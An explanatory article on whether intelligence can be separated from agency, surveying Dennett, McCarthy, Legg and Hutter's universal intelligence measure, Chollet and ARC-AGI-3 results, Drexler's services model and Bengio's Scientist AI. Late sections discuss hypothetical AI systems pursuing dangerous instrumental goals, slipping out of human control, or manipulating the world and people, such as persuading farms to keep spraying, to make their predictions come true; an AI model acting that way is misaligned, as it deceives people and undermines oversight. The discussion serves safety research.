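# Intelligence as an ability and agency as a way of viewing a system

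## What do "intelligence", "agency" and "goal" mean here?

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists use the concepts of intelligence and agency to describe people, animals, machines and organisations that behave effectively. Intelligence is roughly the ability to solve problems, and agency is roughly what a thing has when it acts in pursuit of goals. People have both, and ordinary speech seldom needs to distinguish them. One proposal in the philosophy of mind and the theory of artificial intelligence (AI) distinguishes them by treating intelligence as an ability that a system can have without any particular desires, and agency as a perspective that an observer takes when treating a system as something with beliefs and goals. Each half of the proposal has defenders and critics, and the ideas behind it go back at least to the 1940s.

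### Four cases

A rock rolling downhill reliably reaches the bottom, but it solves no problem on the way. If a log lies across the slope, the rock stops there and doesn't look for a way around. Hardly anyone would say the rock wants to be at the bottom, though someone who did would correctly predict its path on most slopes.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy describes a simple thermostat that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and leaves it as it is in between. The thermostat solves only one problem, but it keeps solving it when someone opens a window or the night turns cold. Many people will say that a thermostat is trying to get the room up to twenty degrees, though few believe that it wants anything.

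A chess program finds strong moves in positions that are new to both it and its programmers. In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) observed that a human opponent does best to ask what the program's most rational move would be, given the goals of chess, which amounts to treating the program as a player that wants to win. An ordinary chess program shows no sign of wanting anything outside the game, and it does nothing to stop its opponent from switching it off when it is winning.

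Whether such a program is intelligent is a separate dispute. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) notes that a program can play chess mostly by brute-force search. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, class chess engines as highly skilled but count skill as only part of intelligence. For a small enough task, a look-up table holding the best answer to every input would have perfect skill and no other intelligence. The working definition in *A General Theory of Intelligence* is based instead on whether and how a system's behaviour changes as its experience grows. By that standard, a program that plays its thousandth game exactly as it played its first would fail, however well it plays, while AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, would have a stronger claim to intelligence.

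A company solves problems that no single employee could, such as designing an airliner, and it changes its methods when prices or laws change. Newspapers report that it wants a larger share of the market. Its staff may want different things, and it is hard to say what part of the company does the wanting. McCarthy still listed corporations, along with dogs and computer operating systems, among the things whose beliefs one can discuss.

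### The terms

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems across many situations, including ones that nothing prepared the system for. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers about seventy definitions. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is Intelligence?*, they found that the definitions converge on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That wording contains both "agent" and "goals", so anyone who wants to separate intelligence from agency must either avoid it or show that the two words don't undermine the separation. Under the definition used here, intelligence comes in degrees. The rock has none, and the thermostat has almost none, since it responds to one kind of disturbance in one way. The chess program has a great deal of ability within a single game, and the company can take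 on problems that its founders never thought of.

Agency is what people ascribe to a system when they explain its behaviour by goals it pursues. This definition leaves open whether agency belongs to the system or to the description, because this is disputed. A goal is a state of affairs that behaviour aims at, or that an observer describes it as aiming at, such as a room at twenty degrees or checkmate. A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal, as when a chess program captures a rook in order to win.

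Desire is a narrower concept than goal. A desire is a state of the system that, together with its beliefs, moves it to act. When a passenger types a destination into a driverless taxi, the taxi's behaviour acquires a goal, but whether the taxi has a desire depends on whether one of its internal states plays that role. Self-interest is narrower still, and means giving weight to one's own survival, resources or welfare for their own sake.

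In ordinary speech, people tend to conflate reaching an outcome, having a goal and caring about oneself. The rock only reaches an outcome. When we say the thermostat has a goal, we mean that it also responds to changes in the room's temperature by bringing it back to the set level. This doesn't imply that the thermostat cares what happens to it, and it won't resist being dismantled.

A robot that monitors its own battery and drives to a charger is a harder case. Sritriratanarak and Garcia hold that this mechanism does exactly what hunger does in an animal, and point out that engineers have built such mechanisms for decades without giving the machines any intelligence. The robot maintains itself, but if it recharges only so that it can finish cleaning the floor, its upkeep is an instrumental goal, and it has no self-interest in the sense used here. Someone who only watched the robot drive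 to its charger could not tell whether its upkeep was an instrumental goal or an end in itself.

### The ability claim and the perspective claim

The proposed distinction consists of two claims. The first, the ability claim, is that intelligence is an ability and implies no particular wants, so we can know that a system can solve hard problems without knowing what goals it has. The moderate version of this claim is that great intelligence could accompany any of a wide range of goals. The strong version is that a system could be intelligent and have no goals at all. People often treat the two versions as the same. *Universal Intelligence* says that a definition of intelligence should not be limited to any particular set of goals. This fits the moderate version but leaves the strong one open, since a measure can be neutral between goals and still require a system to have some.

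The perspective claim is that agency is a way of viewing a system, so an observer can view any system as agentic or as inanimate. For example, a surgeon can view a patient as a set of organs and vessels during an operation and as a person with plans an hour later. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, puts the claim most bluntly, stating that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent.

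Not every such view is worth taking, however. According to the essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), an object qualifies in Dennett's theory when we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. Saying that a rock wants to reach the bottom of a slope is not useful, because it does not improve the predictions of anyone who knows that rocks roll down slopes. There can also be more than two ways to view a system. The forum post *a phylogeny of agents* imagines an economist, a biologist and a cognitive scientist looking at the same ant colony and seeing a market, an organism and an information processor. Each has good evidence and would insist on having found what the colony fundamentally is, which conflicts with the claim that agency is a way of viewing a system.

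### Where the ideas came from

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow made it respectable again to describe machines as having purposes. Their essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), grew out of wartime work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when an anti-aircraft shell arrived, according to Andrew Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The essay classifies an object's behaviour by looking only at its input and output, ignoring what the object is made of. Behaviour is passive when all its energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws an object or when a rock rolls downhill and gravity supplies the energy. Behaviour is active when the object itself supplies energy, and active behaviour is either random or purposeful.

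"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully. A clock does not, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands do not move towards a final position. A gun does not either, because it can be fired at random.

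The torpedo works by negative feedback. Signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it, so the size of the remaining error controls the behaviour. A machine chasing a moving light will swing back and forth in growing arcs if its corrections are too strong. A patient with damage to the cerebellum shows the same growing oscillation when asked to lift a glass of water to the mouth, and spills the water. This account also removed an old objection to talk of purpose, that it seemed to require a cause that comes later than its effect, because the error signal comes before the correction it produces.

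Rosenblueth and colleagues are inconsistent about whether purpose belongs to a system or to an observer's interpretation of it. Their phrase "may be interpreted", which they concede is vague, suggests that purpose depends on an observer. But within a page they also call some machines intrinsically purposeful and write that the purpose of a voluntary act is "not a matter of arbitrary interpretation but a physiological fact".

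For Dennett, whether a thing counts as an "intentional system" depends on how an observer tries to explain and predict what it does. An observer who assumes that the thing is rational takes the intentional stance. The physical stance predicts from material make-up and the laws of physics, and the design stance assumes that the thing works as it was meant to. The choice among them is pragmatic, so a chess computer's opponent, designer and repairman can each take a different stance without contradicting the others. Dennett answered the worry that the computer does not really have beliefs and desires by saying that his definition does not imply that it does. The predictions are the same whether one speaks of the computer's desires or its "goal-specifications".

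McCarthy found Dennett's views very similar to his own and took up a question they left open, namely which beliefs and goals to ascribe to which machine. He called an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs these to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly to provoke.

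Talking about a system's beliefs and attempts is more useful when the system is larger. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, the household wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water's temperature. Neither thermostat was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Describing the system in terms of beliefs and attempts had given the household a list of faults to check.

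McCarthy also offered a more technical kind of definition, which gives criteria for criticising any proposed assignment of beliefs to a machine instead of defining belief outright. The beliefs should be fairly consistent, change in reasonable ways as observations come in, and make the machine's actions look like sensible means to its goals. They should also be few. A stone that does not change or behave gives us nothing to explain, so the best assignment gives it no beliefs. Complexity does not determine whether a system can easily be ascribed beliefs. McCarthy thought it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, which is far more complex than a thermostat.

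He conjectured that systems of practical interest would rarely have two very different assignments of equal merit. He compared the task to breaking a cipher, where a second solution almost never turns up unless the message is very short. His own thermostat example seems simple enough to be an exception, since he described two ways of assigning beliefs to it and could not say which was better.

### Why one can hold either claim without the other

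The ability claim is about what follows from being good at solving problems, while the perspective claim is about what kind of fact it is that a system has a goal. A position on one doesn't settle the other, and most combinations of positions appear in the literature.

McCarthy comes closest to accepting both claims. He thought that a Martian or a machine would need intellectual structures like ours to solve problems like ours, but would not need to share the many accidental features of human motives. He wrote that intelligent behaviour would not require love and hate, and that even a machine with arbitrarily high problem-solving ability might not need beliefs about its own welfare or that of others. He offered these as opinions and said he was not presenting the arguments for them. He also accepts the perspective claim only with qualifications, since his criteria make some ascriptions better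 than others and tie them to the states of the machine.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia accept the ability claim and treat agency as a property that a system has regardless of how an observer chooses to view it. They consider a simple control system an agent because it has a goal and makes decisions toward it. A system that makes nonsensical decisions is still an agent, but a stupid one, so agency and intelligence vary separately. Their position supports the moderate ability claim better than the strong one, because they count planning as part of intelligence and define it as choosing actions that lead to a desired state of the world.

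Someone could also accept the perspective claim and reject the ability claim. They would hold that agency is a way of viewing things, and that any sufficiently intelligent system, viewed that way, will turn out to want certain things, including its own survival. Dennett comes close to this view when he imagines the inhabitants of a distant planet and says we cannot suppose they normally desire their own destruction. But he is discussing creatures that, unlike a chess program, were shaped by natural selection, and he takes their need to survive as given when working out what they want.

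In *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2020) links the two claims more closely. He starts from McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. He adds that a system counts as achieving goals when an observer finds it more useful to look at its results than at its inner workings. A resident understands a thermostat by its outcome, while a technician repairing it understands it by its mechanism, so only the resident has reason to describe it as achieving a goal. If goals depend on the observer and intelligence depends on goals, then intelligence depends on the observer too. Sutton's definition is compatible with the moderate ability claim because it favours no particular goal, but it rules out intelligence without goals.

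In *Agency in Humans and AI*, the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton (2026) reject the perspective claim and challenge the ability claim. They describe agency as a matter of internal architecture and list seven capacities that a system may have to different degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A sponge larva that swims toward light has a few of these capacities and a grain of sand tossed by the current has none, so they call the two fundamentally different even where their paths look alike. They also argue that intelligence could not have emerged unless agency had evolved alongside it, because a system comes to solve problems for itself by acting and learning from the result.

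That argument bears on the strong ability claim but has little relevance to the moderate one. Chai and Railton themselves note that people still supply most of the goals of present AI systems, which suggests that the same machinery can serve many different goals. An account of how intelligence arose in animals also does not by itself show that a system must keep pursuing goals to stay intelligent.

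## Can problem-solving ability be defined without saying what a system wants?

Several researchers have defined intelligence precisely enough to measure it, so we can check whether their definitions refer to what the system wants. *Universal Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, gives the most general of these definitions, a mathematical formula for an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

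### Legg and Hutter's measure

The agent in the formula is a policy, written π, which gives the probability of each action for every history of inputs. Legg and Hutter place no conditions on what produces the actions. It could be a person pressing keys, or an algorithm that outputs the digits of the square root of e regardless of its inputs.

An environment, written μ, is a rule of the same kind. After each action it gives the probability of every possible observation and reward. The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are heavily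 biased, an intelligent player will notice after several rounds and change the guess.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward that policy π collects in environment μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total reward is at most 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so the formula can't count them all equally. It weights them by their simplicity. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no short program will produce it. The weight is 2 to the power of minus K(μ), so each extra bit halves it. The universal intelligence of a policy, Υ(π), is the sum over all these environments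 of the weight times the expected reward:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a polynomial that fits all four numbers gives 58 as the next. The weights favour agents that also prefer the simpler explanation.

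An agent that acts at random scores low because it exploits no regularity. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low because it plays only chess, which has a small weight since it takes a long program to describe. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and usually repeats it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the greatest expected reward under these weights, scores highest. No computer can run AIXI or calculate a policy's exact score, because K is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward.

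In the formula, the environment determines what earns reward, so the goal is part of the problem and no term represents what the agent wants. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent but decided against it, because each agent would then have only one goal. They do describe the agent as having the goal of maximising reward, but the mathematics doesn't depend on this description. Even an algorithm that pursues no goal, such as one that outputs the digits of the square root of e, has a score.

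Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe a twin of AIXI that chooses the action with the least expected reward. The twin gets the lowest possible score on Legg and Hutter's intelligence formula, though this takes as much foresight as AIXI needs to get the highest. The formula therefore measures ability only in systems whose behaviour is directed at getting reward. A low score doesn't distinguish a system that cannot get reward from one that avoids it.

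### Why the ranking depends on the reference machine

Suppose only three environments count, and their shortest programs are 2, 3 and 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist gets the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets 0.6 in each. On a second reference machine, the first two environments swap weights.

| Environment | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
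|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/32 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |

On the first machine the specialist scores 0.25 and the generalist 0.244, so the specialist is slightly more intelligent. On the second machine, although neither agent has changed, the specialist's score falls to 0.125 and the generalist's stays at 0.244.

Legg and Hutter describe K as nearly independent of the reference machine. A translation program lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator to any K. But K is an exponent in the formula, so one extra bit halves an environment's weight and ten extra bits divide it by about a thousand. A difference that hardly matters in a measure of complexity can therefore reverse a ranking of agents, which a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, never does.

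Leike and Hutter prove that changing the reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. In one construction, an environment gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward forever otherwise. On a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI as built for the original machine scores almost nothing, while any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1. A similar construction gives the most weight to an environment that punishes every departure from a chosen policy. This can bring any computable policy, including doing nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

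One could try to rank policies without weights, placing one above another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that no policy ranks above another in this way if all computable environments count. Whenever one policy does better than a second in some environment, there is another environment that rewards the second for acting differently and punishes the first.

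One could also look for a natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the contrived machines in these proofs should count as unnatural, but they knew of no accepted standard of naturalness. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for one by asking how easily universal machines simulate one another, but the calculation had no stable answer. Requiring a short translation to some trusted machine doesn't help, because someone still has to choose that machine. Not everyone accepts the principle behind the weights, either. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which deals with decisions made on incomplete data, endorses the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

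Intelligence on this measure depends on an observer's choice of which problems count most. After that choice, a policy's score is a fact about the policy, whether or not anyone regards it as an agent. Intelligence therefore does not depend on an observer in the way that agency does under the perspective claim. Most everyday comparisons are unaffected, because the proofs show only that no ranking holds for every conceivable list of problems. A person outperforms a stone on any list that people have had reason to care about.

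### Skill and intelligence

You can't tell from a system's high expected reward how the system achieved it. Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure that gives later rewards less weight, and they point out that an agent could do well on it by memorising what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period. Such an agent would be a huge look-up table.

To address this problem, the AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system has before it starts, such as built-in rules. Experience is the practice or data it gets, and generalisation is difficult when new tasks differ greatly from that experience.

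Suppose two people learn a card game and end up playing equally well, but one needed five rounds of practice and the other five hundred. They now have the same skill, but if they began with the same knowledge of cards, the first has shown more intelligence. Chollet calls skill merely the output of the process of intelligence. A developer can also increase a system's skill by adding more rules or data, and the system may then do its tasks very well but fail at others. By this standard, the enormous number of games that AlphaZero played against itself is evidence of lower intelligence.

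Legg and Hutter had noticed part of this. They asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and answered that dealing with a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while intelligence is the ability to adapt quickly. Fast learners score higher on their formula because they collect more reward in a new environment, but the formula doesn't lower an agent's score for what it already knew.

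Chollet's definition doesn't mention wants either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), finds that his definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals, and that it leaves open whether performing tasks on request would be enough. Each task still needs a standard of success, or there would be no skill to acquire. Somebody also has to choose the scope of tasks. Chollet states his choice openly, recommending that general AI be compared with human intelligence and start from similar prior knowledge.

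In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a more practical worry, that a test based on defining intelligence as efficient learning may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

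### A game without instructions

The tests are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The solver knows what kind of answer to give in these versions, but not in the third, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

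ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games have no instructions and contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A level ends when the player meets its win condition, which the player has to discover along with the effects of the controls. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

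Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

In keeping with Chollet's definition, the score depends on how many moves a player needs in a game it has never seen. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. The formula divides the number of moves in a human baseline by the number the AI system made, and squares the result. If the baseline for a level is 10 moves and the system takes 100, it scores 1 per cent. A system that tries everything until something works will score close to zero even if it finishes.

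The games in ARC-AGI-3 require the player to discover a goal rather than choose one. The prompt in the official runs at launch began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model had to find out what counted as winning, which the designers had already decided. The foundation therefore overstates what the games require when it lists goal-setting among the abilities they test and writes that the player must decide what to aim for from its "own intrinsic drive" and cues in the environment. Legg and Hutter's framework also requires an agent to learn what earns reward. ARC-AGI-3 tests this in practice, with much less feedback along the way.

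When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best AI system on the official leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

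The Standard figure is the one to use when comparing models. The news site TNW points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the same harness. With Astra at its highest reasoning setting, scores on the two harnesses differed by about 36 percentage points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that loses its earlier reasoning after every move is in some respects a different player from one that keeps it, so whoever runs the test has to decide what counts as part of the system.

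A harness can also supply the skill. In the foundation's early trials, Opus 4.6 scored zero on one game by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. On another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. By Chollet's standard, much of the credit for the 97.1 per cent belongs to the researchers.

Astra's results are harder to explain this way, because neither of ARC Prize's harnesses contains strategies for the games. With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, partly because the games, unlike most problems outside them, have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals.

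### Goals that belong to the task

All of these definitions refer to success at something, and McCarthy's does so explicitly: "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The words "computational part" exclude advantages of body and equipment, so a climber who breaks a leg can achieve fewer goals but is no less intelligent. According to Andy Matuschak's notes, *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence*, the rest of the definition troubled Richard Sutton, who asked what it means for something to achieve goals and how we could know that it has any. His question challenges the ability claim, because if we have to establish that a system has goals before we can ask how well it achieves them, we cannot define intelligence without agency.

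Sutton's own answer, that goals depend on what an observer finds useful, still ties intelligence to goals. He later went further and, with three colleagues, hypothesised that maximising total reward may be enough to understand intelligence and its associated abilities, as AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) reports. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, makes the objection more general, arguing that any definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve a variety of goals, including Legg and Hutter's, implies some form of agency in whatever achieves them.

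A defender of the ability claim can reply that a task may have a goal that the system doesn't share. An exam has a standard of success, and a candidate who doesn't care about passing may still meet it. Similarly, anyone can score a policy against a reward without assuming that the policy is trying to obtain it.

Calderonio's own thought experiment supports a version of this reply. He imagines a car factory that runs without people once someone presses a start button. When a part is missing one day, the robots make a substitute from other parts and finish a working car that differs from the blueprint. Calderonio denies that they decided to adapt, because they only carried out a program that already allowed for adaptation, and people had given them their purpose. If he is right, the factory solved a problem that nobody had foreseen without having a goal of its own.

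His reasons don't quite establish this. The origin of a goal doesn't determine whether a system now has it, since a soldier can adopt an officer's goal. It also doesn't matter much that somebody had to press the button, since people often start work because someone else woke them. To know whether the factory has the goal, we would need to know whether something inside it represents a finished car and guides the repairs.

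The reply succeeds as a point about definitions, because a measure of ability needs a standard of success, and a tester can supply one without knowing what the system wants or whether it wants anything. It is less convincing as a description of the systems that would score well. Suppose two games look identical, except that the left-hand button scores points in one and the right-hand button scores points in the other. No fixed pattern of presses does well in both, so a successful player must respond to which button scores. The wider the range of games, the more closely a successful player's behaviour has to depend on what counts as success in each, and the more natural it is to describe the player as pursuing success.

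ARC Prize found that Astra's notes tracked objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that the model had made up for the games. An unfinished plan, combined with what the notes record about the game, affects the next move, so it plays part of the role that a desire plays in a person. But these plans concern coloured shapes on a grid, and the Standard harness carries the notes forward only within a single game, so they are not evidence that the model wants anything beyond that game.

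The objection doesn't defeat the moderate ability claim, since the same system can adopt different standards of success at different times. These measures give less support to the strong claim that a system could be intelligent and have no goals at all. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective, but they say its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is a good reason to leave such agents out of a measure, but it doesn't show that they are impossible.

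## Can a system handle new situations and want nothing?

The strong ability claim needs an example of a system that solves unfamiliar problems and has no goals. Programs that only make predictions are the best candidates so far. AlphaFold, developed by Google DeepMind, predicts the shape a protein will fold into from its sequence of amino acids, even if nobody has measured that shape. Chai and Railton note that people do not typically consider AlphaFold an agent, because it takes no actions other than making predictions. It doesn't choose which protein to work on or do anything to the protein afterwards.

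AlphaFold may be given new proteins, but it always solves the same kind of problem. It shows that a system can be very good at one kind of unfamiliar problem without any sign of wanting something. The dispute is over systems that can handle many kinds of problems.

### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that even a system with general intelligence could be a tool that wants nothing. The essayist Gwern quotes his case at length and argues against it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores several routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings, and the program has no reason to trick her into accepting it.

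In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. He thought it was a category error to say that a tool wants anything, and that programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software.

The separation is less clear when the calculation is hard. Gwern replies that an intelligent enough tool would contain its own planners, which might arrive at dangerous instrumental goals while working out how to search. Google Maps avoids this risk because its search is simple, so it is weak evidence about a tool that has to figure out how to approach a problem nobody anticipated.

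The engineer Eric Drexler proposes a different way to get general ability without a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects that studies of very capable AI usually picture it as the mind of a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He starts instead from the fact that people make AI systems through research and development, and that the systems perform tasks, which he calls services. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI could automate these too, which would produce a growing supply of new services.

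Suppose a hospital buys a new kind of scanner and no existing program can read its images. In Drexler's scheme, the hospital would ask a development service for one, and the service would collect examples, then train and test the program. The finished program would only read scans, much as AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes. In his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler wrote that "Automated service development is general intelligence". His scheme still allows for agents, which he described as "a class of service-providing products" that progress does not depend on (quoted in the EA Forum's reference entry *Comprehensive AI Services*).

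In this scheme, the ability to handle new situations belongs to the development service and everything it can draw on. These parts don't need a shared, lasting goal, because the hospital decides what it needs and someone else decides what to order next. But a service that notices a failed test, changes the program and tests it again is directing its behaviour towards a working product, at least until it delivers one. Drexler therefore gives good reason to think that general ability does not require a single overarching goal, but less reason to think that it can do without temporary goals.

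### How a Scientist AI would answer a question

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system with broad knowledge and no goals at all, which they call a Scientist AI. They fear that people could lose control of very capable agents, and they want to remove one of the ingredients that make an agent dangerous. They identify three ingredients:

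- **Intelligence** is the ability to acquire and use knowledge.
- **Affordances** are the actions a system can take. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and have none.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal.

A chess program is goal-directed on this account because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs is not goal-directed if it has learned only to give accurate probabilities. It would have a preference if its designers artificially weighted cats twice as heavily as dogs.

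A Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories about what causes what, and an inference machine would use these theories to calculate how probable an answer is. Suppose a group of beekeepers asks whether their dying colonies will recover if nearby farms stop spraying a pesticide. The world model might generate two theories, one that the pesticide is killing the bees and another that a mite is. It would weight each theory by how simple the theory is and how well it explains the records. As in Legg and Hutter's measure, each extra bit in a theory's description halves the theory's initial weight.

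If the pesticide theory is two bits shorter, it starts with four times the weight of the mite theory. If the records are twice as probable under the mite theory, the ratio falls to two to one, so the pesticide theory ends up with a probability of 2/3 and the mite theory with 1/3. The inference machine then averages what the theories predict. In symbols, with X for the question, Y for the answer, D for the data and T for a theory:

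P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

If recovery has a probability of 0.9 under the pesticide theory and 0.3 under the mite theory, its overall probability is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7. In practice there would be too many theories to list, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average.

The system would also distinguish what is true from what people write, a distinction that isn't built into a model that only imitates text. If a farmer writes in a log that spraying stopped in May, the world model treats the entry as an event with several possible causes, including that spraying did stop in May or that the farmer wants to avoid blame.

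The Scientist AI could also help design experiments. It would estimate which test, such as treating half the hives for mites, would probably reduce its uncertainty most. People would then run the test and add the results to the data. Bengio and colleagues conclude that science may not need AI agents, and cite protein-structure prediction as the best-known case of progress without one.

They also describe ways goals could re-emerge. If training rewarded long-term accuracy, the system could do well by making the world more predictable. Some predictions are self-fulfilling, as when a forecast influences an election, so several answers could each be correct and the system could choose among them. To prevent this, users could ask how probable an event would be if nobody ever saw the answer. The system would also keep no memory between questions, because an agent needs a lasting record of what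 it is pursuing.

A user could still turn the Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what someone with a certain goal would do next, doing that, reporting what happened and asking again. This supports the claim that intelligence is an ability, because the goal comes from the user and setting up the loop doesn't change what the system knows.

The Scientist AI's training selects for accuracy, but this is the trainer's standard of success, like the pass mark in an exam. Whether the trained system itself has accuracy as a goal depends on whether it would act to make its answers correct, for example by persuading the farms to keep spraying after it had predicted that they would. The design aims to rule this out and is coherent, but in 2025 it was still a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no one who had tried the necessary inference methods at the scale of the leading AI systems.

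### Why learning adds beliefs but not desires

The Scientist AI depends on the assumption that a system can keep learning without coming to want anything. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophical paper, argues for a version of this assumption using a theory of action usually traced to David Hume. In this theory, an agent needs both beliefs and desires to act. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations, so learning more can help an agent reach a destination but does not give it one.

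Beliefs also differ from desires in that evidence can produce and correct them. A person who believes it is raining can look out of the window and be corrected by a dry street, but the dry street does not show that a wish for rain is mistaken. According to the paper, a person can come to wish for rain only because of some desire connected with rain, such as a desire for a good harvest. New desires therefore have to come from earlier desires or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection.

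The paper calls a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position is much less productive. It can produce a desire to move a pawn, but not a desire to make paper clips. If AlphaZero had the more productive desire to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. The paper concludes that a specialised system cannot turn itself into a general agent just by getting better at what it does.

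AlphaZero also has no beliefs about people, which weakens the example. A program that knew nothing beyond the board would behave the same way whether it wanted to win this position or to win as many matches as possible. The paper follows Dennett in ascribing desires only where they help with prediction, and here either desire leads to the same predictions. So AlphaZero's narrowness could be due to either its desires or its limited knowledge.

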